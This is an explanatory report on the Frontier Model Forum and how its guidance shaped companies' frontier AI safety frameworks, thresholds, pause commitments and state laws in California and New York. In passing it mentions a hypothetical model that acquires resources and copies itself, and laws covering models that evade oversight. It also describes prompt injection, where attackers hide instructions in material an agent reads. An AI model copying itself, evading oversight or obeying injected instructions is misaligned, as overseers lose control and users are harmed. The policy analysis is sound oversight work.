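# The Frontier Model Forum and the standardization of frontier safety frameworks

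## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what is a frontier safety framework?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body through which six large AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) work out common safety practices for their frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Four of the six developers founded the Forum in July 2023. Much of what it has published since 2024 is about frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for, what results trigger action, and what it will then do.

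A research non-profit and a few companies, not the Forum, invented these frameworks in 2023. Governments asked for more of them in May 2024, and the Forum published its first guidance on their contents that November. Any judgment of the Forum's influence has to account for that order of events.

### Founding and membership

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. The announcement, published on OpenAI's site as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), lists four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum has since dropped the last aim. According to its current page, *Our mission*, it has three mandates (best practices and standards, the science of safety, and information sharing)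 and concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on advanced cyberattacks.

The Forum launched five days after the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. One commitment, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*, was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards, so the Forum at least partly fulfilled a promise to a government. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the Forum lent weight to the commitments but noted that three of the seven companies (Amazon, Meta and Inflection) were missing. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024. Inflection is still not a member.

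To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The founders first defined frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models. Read literally, no model could meet that definition for long. The Forum now counts any general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, and says it chose a broad definition to include more companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, applicants must also publicly acknowledge the risks of frontier models, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them, show that their internal reviews can delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and commit to at least three years of funding.

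### Who runs it, who pays, and what it cannot do

Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has been executive director since October 2023. An operating board of company representatives oversees him. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each member. Four of them hold policy or external-affairs jobs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

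The founders also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", and repeated the promise three months later in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Neither the Forum's governance page nor its annual report mentions such a board. By the Forum's own account, everyone above the executive director works for a company that the Forum's guidance is meant for.

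Members' fees fund the Forum's work. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, very little compared with what its members spend. The Forum openly relies on members' technical staff for expertise.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organization, the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Such organizations may lobby, and on launch day Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wondered whether the Forum was "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying", though it does communicate with government. Its *Publications* page lists five written responses to US government consultations, from September 2024 to March 2026, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

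The Forum has no visible power over a company once it has joined. Its membership page lists conditions of entry but no procedure for inspecting a member's safety tests or for penalizing or expelling a member, and its guidance is advisory. Three of the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now seem to want something firmer. They reportedly plan a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on the self-regulator for US brokerage firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has yet set out the authority's enforcement powers.

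The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which has made grants to outside researchers. The four founders and several philanthropists contributed about $12 million to the fund. In March 2025, all six Forum members signed an agreement that lets them voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter security and testing at each higher level, and implied that the company would pause training if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic credited the underlying idea to ARC Evals, a research non-profit now called METR.

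A week later, the non-profit METR published its own primer, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR defines an RSP as a policy that specifies the level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve.

METR gives the example of a language model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work of making a biological weapon. Its developer would need safeguards that reliably prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help. It would also need security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. A developer without such safeguards should not deploy the model, even internally.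 If its security is inadequate, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with that ability until the security is good enough. The framework commits the company to test for the ability and sets out in advance what the company will do if the test finds it.

METR thought this could appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who found the fear premature, since development would stop only if dangerous abilities appeared. The approach therefore depends on tests for those abilities, but METR admitted that the science of such tests was very new and that nobody could be sure of building ones that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

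It listed five parts of a good policy:

- limits (which observations would show that it is unsafe to continue)
- protections (which safeguards are necessary)
- evaluation (how the developer will catch warning signs promptly)
- response (whether it is prepared to pause)
- accountability (how outsiders can tell that it is keeping its word)

METR also wrote that it did not intend these policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future". It revised that passage in October 2023, after readers worried that the original would give the opposite impression.

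Governments took up the idea within weeks. Six companies published accounts of their safety policies before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists them, and they are the same six companies that now make up the Forum. OpenAI adopted its own framework, the Preparedness Framework, before the end of the year.

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments, at a summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including all six members of the Forum, which Amazon and Meta had joined the day before. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The promise was voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North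 America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Meserole said that the Forum looked forward to working with others "to turn the commitments into practice". By March 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The Forum published its first brief on frameworks on 8 November 2024, almost fourteen months after Anthropic's policy and nearly six months after the Seoul summit. By then Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a start-up, Magic, had published frameworks, and METR had compared the existing ones for common elements. The Forum cites all of this work. In its annual report it nevertheless claims "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks", which is hard to reconcile with the dates unless it counts what its members had done separately. The Forum may have helped its members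 privately before November 2024, but its public contribution was to write down what the early frameworks had in common.

### The five components

That first brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of frontier AI safety frameworks, describes itself as "a preliminary consensus among member firms", based on the Seoul Commitments, the members' own frameworks and expert advice. It says that other approaches may also satisfy the Commitments. The footnotes link each of the five components to one or more of the eight Commitments, whose full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

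| Component | Seoul Commitments | What the signatories promised there |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | I | To assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment |
| Thresholds | II | To set out when a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they decided |
| Assessment | I, II | To assess the risks, and check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is close to one |
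| Mitigation | III, IV, V | To explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, what happens if they cannot, and to keep improving them |
| Governance | VI, VII, VIII | To assign roles and resources, be open about how they carry out the promises, and explain what part outsiders play |

**Risk identification** means deciding which dangers the framework covers. The Forum names two: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. A company should explain how it gets an accurate picture of each risk, for example through threat modeling, a structured way of tracing how a model could lead to harm. The Forum lists increasingly autonomous models only as a possible later addition, because it saw no broad consensus on further risks. The idea was broader at first. One of the two worked examples in METR's primer was a model that could acquire resources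 and copy itself, and Anthropic's first policy included autonomy as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Seoul Commitment I does not name particular dangers.

The second component is the threshold. Most frameworks use a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could enable extreme harm if its developer released it without further safeguards. The Forum is frank that ability stands in here for risk, which is what people really care about, and it leaves companies free to define thresholds by the likelihood or severity of harm instead. Either way they should give their reasons and, "as appropriate", disclose what advice they took from outside experts or their home governments. (A footnote attributes the language on outside advice to Commitment I. It is in fact in Commitment II.)

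Companies assess a model to find out whether it has reached a threshold. The framework should describe the planned tests, how often they take place, and when (for example, before deployment or also during training). One option in the brief is to retest each time a model's relevant capabilities have grown by a factor of two, four or six. The Forum does not choose among these numbers, so a company on the loosest schedule could let capabilities grow sixfold between tests. The Forum asks companies only to "consider" committing to publish results, with due care for anything that might help an attacker or spoil a test.

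For a model that crosses a threshold, the framework should describe **mitigation**, which covers security against theft and safeguards against misuse after release. If effective safeguards do not exist, companies commit to "appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment". The Forum calls this a key requirement of the Seoul Commitments and finds it in every framework that existed at the time. But the Seoul text is blunter, and Commitment IV commits signatories in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The Forum's version adds the word "public", which matters because a company can use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. The example in METR's primer had ruled out such internal use.

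**Governance**, the last component, covers who ensures that the company follows its own framework, who may change it, and what outsiders get to see. The brief's wording is softest here. Frameworks "may list" the company's arrangements for internal compliance, "to the extent feasible", whereas the signatories in Seoul said they would assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. They also agreed, in Commitment VII, to give trusted actors such as their home governments the more detailed information that they could not make public. The brief has no equivalent of that commitment, and it leaves the details of outside checks to future publications.

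Some of this caution comes from the eight Seoul Commitments, which already use the phrase "as appropriate" four times. The main text of the brief uses it six times, three of them under governance. The verbs changed more, from "will" to "should" and in places to "may" or "should consider". This may be because companies can make promises about themselves, while an industry body without powers can only recommend. The Forum's six members had all signed the stronger text in May, but the Forum also offered its list as a starting point for other firms. A developer that had never signed the Commitments could follow the list closely while promising much less than the signatories had.

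## What do the Forum's documents ask for, and do companies' frameworks now agree?

In its November 2024 brief, the Forum asked companies to set thresholds but did not specify what a threshold should measure. Three months later, its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared compute, risk, capability and outcome thresholds.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This amount is easy to measure, and models trained with more computation have so far generally been more capable. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a compute threshold can miss a small, dangerous model and lead testers to examine large, harmless ones. The Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

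A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators, for example, cap the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, which they can do because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no such record. Somebody would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum thinks that discussion should include people besides the developers.

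A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and easily transmitted pathogen. Testers can check this more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack, but a capability threshold doesn't account for how people will use the model after release. With an outcome threshold, a company names a catastrophe it wants to prevent, writes scenarios in which a model could help cause it, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of them.

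The Forum settles on capability thresholds as "an effective compromise" between compute thresholds and risk thresholds, mainly because companies can measure capabilities now. It expects risk thresholds to be a more direct basis for decisions if reliable risk estimates become possible. It does not specify how a company should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Two thresholds in sequence

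The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) describes a two-step "if-then" structure under which a company can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The company first adds safeguards, then applies an acceptable deployment threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further.

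The model in METR's biological-weapon example would exceed the first threshold, but with good enough safeguards it could still satisfy the second. The Forum likes this structure because companies don't have to build safeguards long before a danger exists, but they do know when to start so that the safeguards aren't too late.

Companies describe the abilities in some detail but are much vaguer about the acceptable deployment threshold, which determines whether the model is released. In the wording the Forum collected, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" harm. None of these phrases gives a number. An independent critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and that the framework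 therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

### Added risk, compared with what?

The June 2025 report also leaves open a disagreement over what a company should compare a model with when deciding whether it adds too much risk. Under a static baseline, the company compares the model with the world at a fixed date, such as 2023, while under a marginal test it compares the model with whatever tools and models already exist, including those that rivals released last month.

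The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose experts could score risk in points, and a company accepts at most 5 points of added risk. Five models come out in succession, and each makes the world 2 points more dangerous than it was before.

- On a marginal test, every model scores 2, and the company releases all five.
- On a static baseline set before the first model, the scores are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The third model breaches the limit.

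After the fifth release, the added risk is twice the limit, although no single release failed the marginal test. The Forum calls this "risk creep". It also points out that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

The Forum argues that the static baseline could handicap a careful company. If a rival has already released a model as dangerous as the third one, a company that holds back its own version loses customers and prevents little harm, since the ability is already available. The Forum doubts that companies could keep holding models back without industry-wide or international standards. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

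That argument is fairly convincing for one company making one decision. It fails when every company uses it, because each can then cite the others as justification. A static baseline requires companies to act together, and an industry body seems a natural place to arrange that. The Forum wrote that the question "would benefit from harmonized practices" but did not take a position. It suggested that developers might commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current level and share information about their safeguards. Such a standard would fall if the industry's level fell. The Forum's list of publications up to 31 July 2026 includes no later title on baselines.

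According to the Forum, its six members treated the question as follows in June 2025:

| Company | Treatment of the baseline, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Counted "material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | Compared a model without safeguards to a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |
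| Google | Might make its own measures depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones |
| Meta | Counted "net new" outcomes, which existing tools and other frontier models did not already allow |
| Microsoft | Counted uplift over currently available tools, including models that anyone can download |
| OpenAI | Could relax safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable system without comparable protection |

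To use its exception, OpenAI required itself to confirm that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. According to Fortune (2025), the exception meant that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". In the invented example, OpenAI would itself decide whether 2 more points were a meaningful increase.

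Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all used fixed baselines in at least some capability thresholds, although Anthropic looks like the only one in the table. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021. Google's, as METR quotes it from version 3.0 of the company's framework, uses a baseline without generative AI. All three companies looked at their rivals when they decided what safeguards to require. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft compared models with existing tools from the start.

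Anthropic has changed most since then. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company may justify going ahead partly by marginal risk. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both give approval. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Under these rules it could release the third model in the example, but it would have to disclose something like the score of 6 as well as the 2.

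OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. There the company states that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that sentence makes no exception for what rivals do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contained the exception.

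Amazon and Meta still used marginal tests around the end of 2025. Meta's test, as METR quoted it in December, was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Amazon's cyber threshold in January 2026 was based on uplift beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide.

### What the other technical reports settle

The Forum has published four more technical reports on how to implement a framework. The reports give companies a shared vocabulary but leave most decisions to them.

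The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts tests for dangerous abilities into three kinds. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that the company already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment checks for a skill that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of a simulated attack with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model helps. A company can start with a relative assessment, which takes less effort, and move to a harder test if the result cannot rule out that the model has reached the capability threshold. The Forum does not require this order, and writes that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid".

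The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups safeguards into those that limit what a model knows, shape how it responds, detect misuse, control access, or help outsiders defend themselves. It describes layering several safeguards and testing them separately and together. It acknowledges their weaknesses, including that users can sometimes restore knowledge that a developer has removed. But each company still chooses its own safeguards and decides how much remaining risk to accept.

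The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three possible uses for third-party assessment, a check by people outside the company. Outsiders can confirm that the company's own tests support its conclusions, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum asks that assessors have independent judgment, relevant expertise and enough access to do the work. It says companies bring in assessors "where appropriate", but not that every frontier model needs an outside check. It describes its guidance as current practice "rather than prescribed standards".

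Anthropic now goes further than this by requiring outside review when a risk report covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. The reviewing organization must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish its disagreements.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the most specific of the four. It reports an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds: a model that significantly helps non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and one that can carry out an attack from start to finish without human help. The Forum admits that companies have not agreed on what counts as "significant" help, which makes their thresholds hard to compare.

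The thresholds the Forum reproduces from its six members agree less than the summary suggests. Only Amazon's and Microsoft's mention the attacker's skill, and only Meta's and OpenAI's describe attacks automated from end to end. The companies also share few tests. Of nine public benchmarks the Forum lists from members' reports, seven appear next to a single company and none next to more than three, though the list is incomplete.

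Even the choice of risks has changed since. The Forum wrote in February 2026 that every member's framework identified advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. Two of its four thresholds are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one is for automated research.

### How much the frameworks agree

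For the December 2025 version of its comparison, METR, an organization outside the industry, checked twelve companies' frameworks for nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine had capability thresholds, and only seven explained how the company would draw out a model's full abilities during tests.

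The frameworks of the Forum's members look much more alike than those of the other companies. Counting each element once per framework, the six members have 53 of a possible 54, and the six non-members have 36. The members' only missing element is conditions for halting development, which METR did not find in Amazon's framework.

These counts show that the frameworks have the same parts, but not whether those parts require the same things. METR recorded whether an element was present and did not grade its strength, so a vague promise counts as much as a strict one. It also warned that some of the policies differ substantially. According to METR, all six members covered cyberattacks and at least chemical and biological weapons. All but Meta also covered AI that automates AI research, and only Google listed harmful manipulation.

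### What happened to the promise to stop

In November 2024, the Forum found that every framework included a commitment to restrict development or deployment if safeguards were lacking. The commitment was still nearly universal on paper a year later, when METR found conditions for halting deployment or development in eleven of the twelve frameworks. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. The only company with neither was Cohere, which is not a Forum member.

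METR was still using version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, however, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, read the old policy as a commitment to pause if those measures were not ready.

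The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that the company "cannot commit" to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. Its reason is the argument against static baselines, that if only careful developers pause, careless ones set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that accompany a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

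- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

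This does not cover the case in which a competitor with weak safeguards is level with Anthropic. In that case Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it would "strongly consider" doing so, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Commercial pressure would be greatest in this case, which Anthropic also gave as its reason for the rewrite.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. In Anthropic's defense, it changed the policy openly and maintained that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. But a promise to stop is useful to outsiders mainly because it should hold even when the company has strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise before having to act on it.

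OpenAI's promise was tested in 2026. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for a coming model, Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, making it the first model OpenAI had placed there.

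This was a partial pause, and OpenAI alone decided what it covered. Still, the company had set the threshold in advance and acted before it was sure the model had crossed it, which is roughly what METR had in mind in 2023. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards as guiding the pace of the company's work. News that OpenAI was rewriting the framework came the same day.

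The Forum's 2024 finding therefore holds only loosely in 2026. Anthropic still has conditions for delay, but a lack of safeguards alone no longer meets them, because they also depend on its competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework already let the company take rivals into account when deciding which safeguards a model needed. Both policies are noticeably weaker than the unconditional promise in Seoul Commitment IV.

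### How much of the agreement is the Forum's doing

The Forum acknowledges that the basic structure is older than its guidance. OpenAI credits METR with the original proposal and mentions the Forum as one of several sources of feedback on risks.

The Forum had its best chance of influencing the frameworks of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which were published between November 2024 and April 2025. The three companies could work from the Forum's list of components, but they were also approaching the deadline they had accepted in Seoul, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which of the two was the cause. Meta also had some influence on the Forum. It explained its outcome-based approach on 3 February 2025, and the Forum cited it four days later as an emerging kind of threshold.

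Companies did not need to be Forum members to arrive at the same structure. G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, is not a member, but METR found all nine elements in its framework, one more than in Amazon's. Much of the resemblance may come from the Seoul Commitments, which G42 also signed, and from other companies' published frameworks.

The Forum's contribution is easier to see in the vocabulary, such as the two-step account of thresholds and the three kinds of capability assessment. The baseline dispute would have been a better test of its influence, because the Forum openly asked for common practice there. Its members now agree somewhat more on that question, mostly because Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment and made more allowance for marginal risk. Anthropic attributed the change to competition between developers.

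## How was the Forum's work presented to governments, and what did they adopt?

The Forum lists five written comments and one testimony, all addressed to US federal bodies between September 2024 and June 2026. Four of the comments and the testimony are about general-purpose models or AI agents. In these, the Forum asks for research, voluntary guidance and technical standards, and once for voluntary testing by government experts, but never for a new law. The fifth comment, *FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), answers a consultation on AI models for chemistry and biology.

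California and New York have made safety frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, and the EU has come close to doing so. Their requirements look a lot like the Forum's recommendations, but there is little evidence that the Forum was the source.

### What the Forum asked for

Three of the four comments went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency whose AI guidance is voluntary, or to its AI center. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

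| Submission | Official guidance or standards | Government testing | Role of industry practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance on misuse, September 2024 | Clearer voluntary guidance | Not requested | Members' experience as input |
| AI Action Plan, March 2025 | US leadership in international standards | Voluntary tests before and after release | Companies choose whether to take part |
| Outline of a testing standard, September 2025 | A separate part for advanced general-purpose AI | Not requested | The Forum's own reports as a source |
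| Security of AI agents, March 2026 | Voluntary guidance | Research on how to test agents | Developers' existing defenses as a start |
| House testimony, June 2026 | More work on existing standards | More investment in cyber tests | Existing voluntary channels for sharing information |

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024) mostly requests refinements to NIST's draft. In the draft, NIST told developers to document their safety tests in enough detail for others to reproduce them. The Forum agreed that openness helps experts check results, but warned that the details could help attackers and that published test questions could end up in later training data and spoil the test. It suggested publishing some questions and hiding the rest.

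In its comments on the same NIST guidance, the research institute GovAI asked for developers of the most capable models to implement a safety framework as specified in the Seoul Commitments. The Forum did not ask for this, although all six of its members had promised such frameworks less than four months earlier. The AI Alliance, another industry group, asked NIST to build on the Forum's best practices for safety evaluations.

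The Forum made its strongest case for government involvement six months later, when it answered a White House request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Its *FMF Response* (2025) argued that only the government has certain expertise and intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, so companies need its help to test for those dangers. It recommended programs for voluntary testing by government experts and new test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories. It also asked NIST to develop "robust processes" for managing the same risks, but did not mention safety frameworks by name.

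The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) is about AI agents, which can use tools and act over many steps. The Forum's main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It called this an unsolved weakness and asked for more research, realistic tests and guidance on which tools agents should be able to use. Other respondents held similar views. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), which compares the responses to CAISI, lists the Forum, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike as all finding defenses inside the model insufficient.

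Meserole appeared before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. In his written testimony, he said he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He supported no bill, but he advised the subcommittee to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's own, because this would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to disclose what they share with it.

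Meserole also argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would reach 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of that year, and Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%. Meserole saw policymakers' surprise as a reason to improve the existing channels. It could equally be evidence that those channels, including the Forum's, had not been working well enough.

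### From the Forum's reports to official standards

The Forum's most direct attempt to get its own work into an official text was *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). NIST had outlined a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text for standards bodies to start from. The Forum argued that advanced general-purpose models need separate guidance. Testers know what to check in a program that only looks for pneumonia in X-rays, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

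The Forum therefore recommended an appendix on these models and offered four of its technical reports as sources, particularly those on capability assessments and third-party assessments. It also wanted NIST to send the result to the international committee that writes AI standards for ISO and IEC. NIST had already said in its notice about the outline that it expected the text to fit with ISO/IEC standards, so if that happens, it will be weak evidence of the Forum's influence.

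In the same comment, the Forum was less neutral about marginal risk than in its June 2025 report, which set out the case for and against a static baseline without choosing. In September, the Forum told NIST that evaluating marginal risk is "often crucial" and that the standard should give more guidance on how to do so. It wanted testers to compare a model with other available applications and resources. The comment does not mention "risk creep", the danger the Forum had warned of in June.

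The Forum had taken a similar position in 2024, using a search engine as its example. Asking whether a model gives a would-be attacker more help than an online search does is sensible, but the comparison becomes a problem when it includes rival models. The Forum did not ask NIST to rule out fixed baselines, but a standard based on its position could give official support to the approach that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already favored.

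A more formal project began in 2026. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a US standards developer accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is writing INCITS 594, a standard framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), people from industry, government, universities and civil society can take part. The announcement quotes Meserole in support of the standard and lists him as moderator of a conference session on it, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

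This is the clearest sign of the Forum's involvement in official standards, though it does not show who drafted what. An accredited standard would also be better evidence of broad agreement than a Forum report, because the Forum's consensus is among six companies.

### What California and New York require

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects.

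New York's RAISE Act has almost the same list but requires slightly more explanation. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

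In Europe, the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) covers similar topics. Companies can use the voluntary Code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. All three texts include the Forum's five components in some form.

| Component | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | The law defines catastrophic risk, which includes help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks or serious crimes, and models that evade control | Four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation) and a search for others |
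| Thresholds | The developer sets its own | The developer sets measurable risk tiers and justifies what it will accept |
| Assessment | The developer describes its tests and its use of third parties | The developer must test models, usually with independent outside evaluators |
| Mitigation | The developer describes its safeguards and how it protects model weights | The developer needs adequate safeguards and may go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
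| Governance | Internal oversight and a yearly review of the framework | Assigned responsibilities and reports to the EU's AI Office |

The two state laws leave most of the content of a safety framework to the company. Neither sets a capability threshold or an acceptable level of risk, and neither contains anything like the promise in Seoul Commitment IV not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds.

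The California and New York laws are stricter on internal use than the Forum's 2024 brief, which discussed restricting "public deployment". Both require a framework to also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades oversight. The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York's regulator must agree to that other schedule, while in California the developer only has to communicate it.

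The state laws also partly settle the argument about baselines. They do not count information as a catastrophic risk if people can already get it in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore defend what its model reveals by showing that a textbook or website provides much the same information, but not by showing that a rival's model does. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle how to judge a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. Still, it conflicts with the broad comparison with existing alternatives that the Forum recommended to NIST.

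### What the law adds

The state laws differ most from the Forum's guidance in that a company can be punished for ignoring its own framework. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. Even the original limits would be small for companies that spend billions on AI.

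Developers must also report serious incidents, such as the theft of model weights that leads to a death. California gives them 15 days from discovery, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The Forum had asked companies only to "consider" committing to publish results. California also protects employees who report dangers, and New York creates a developer-funded office to administer its law.

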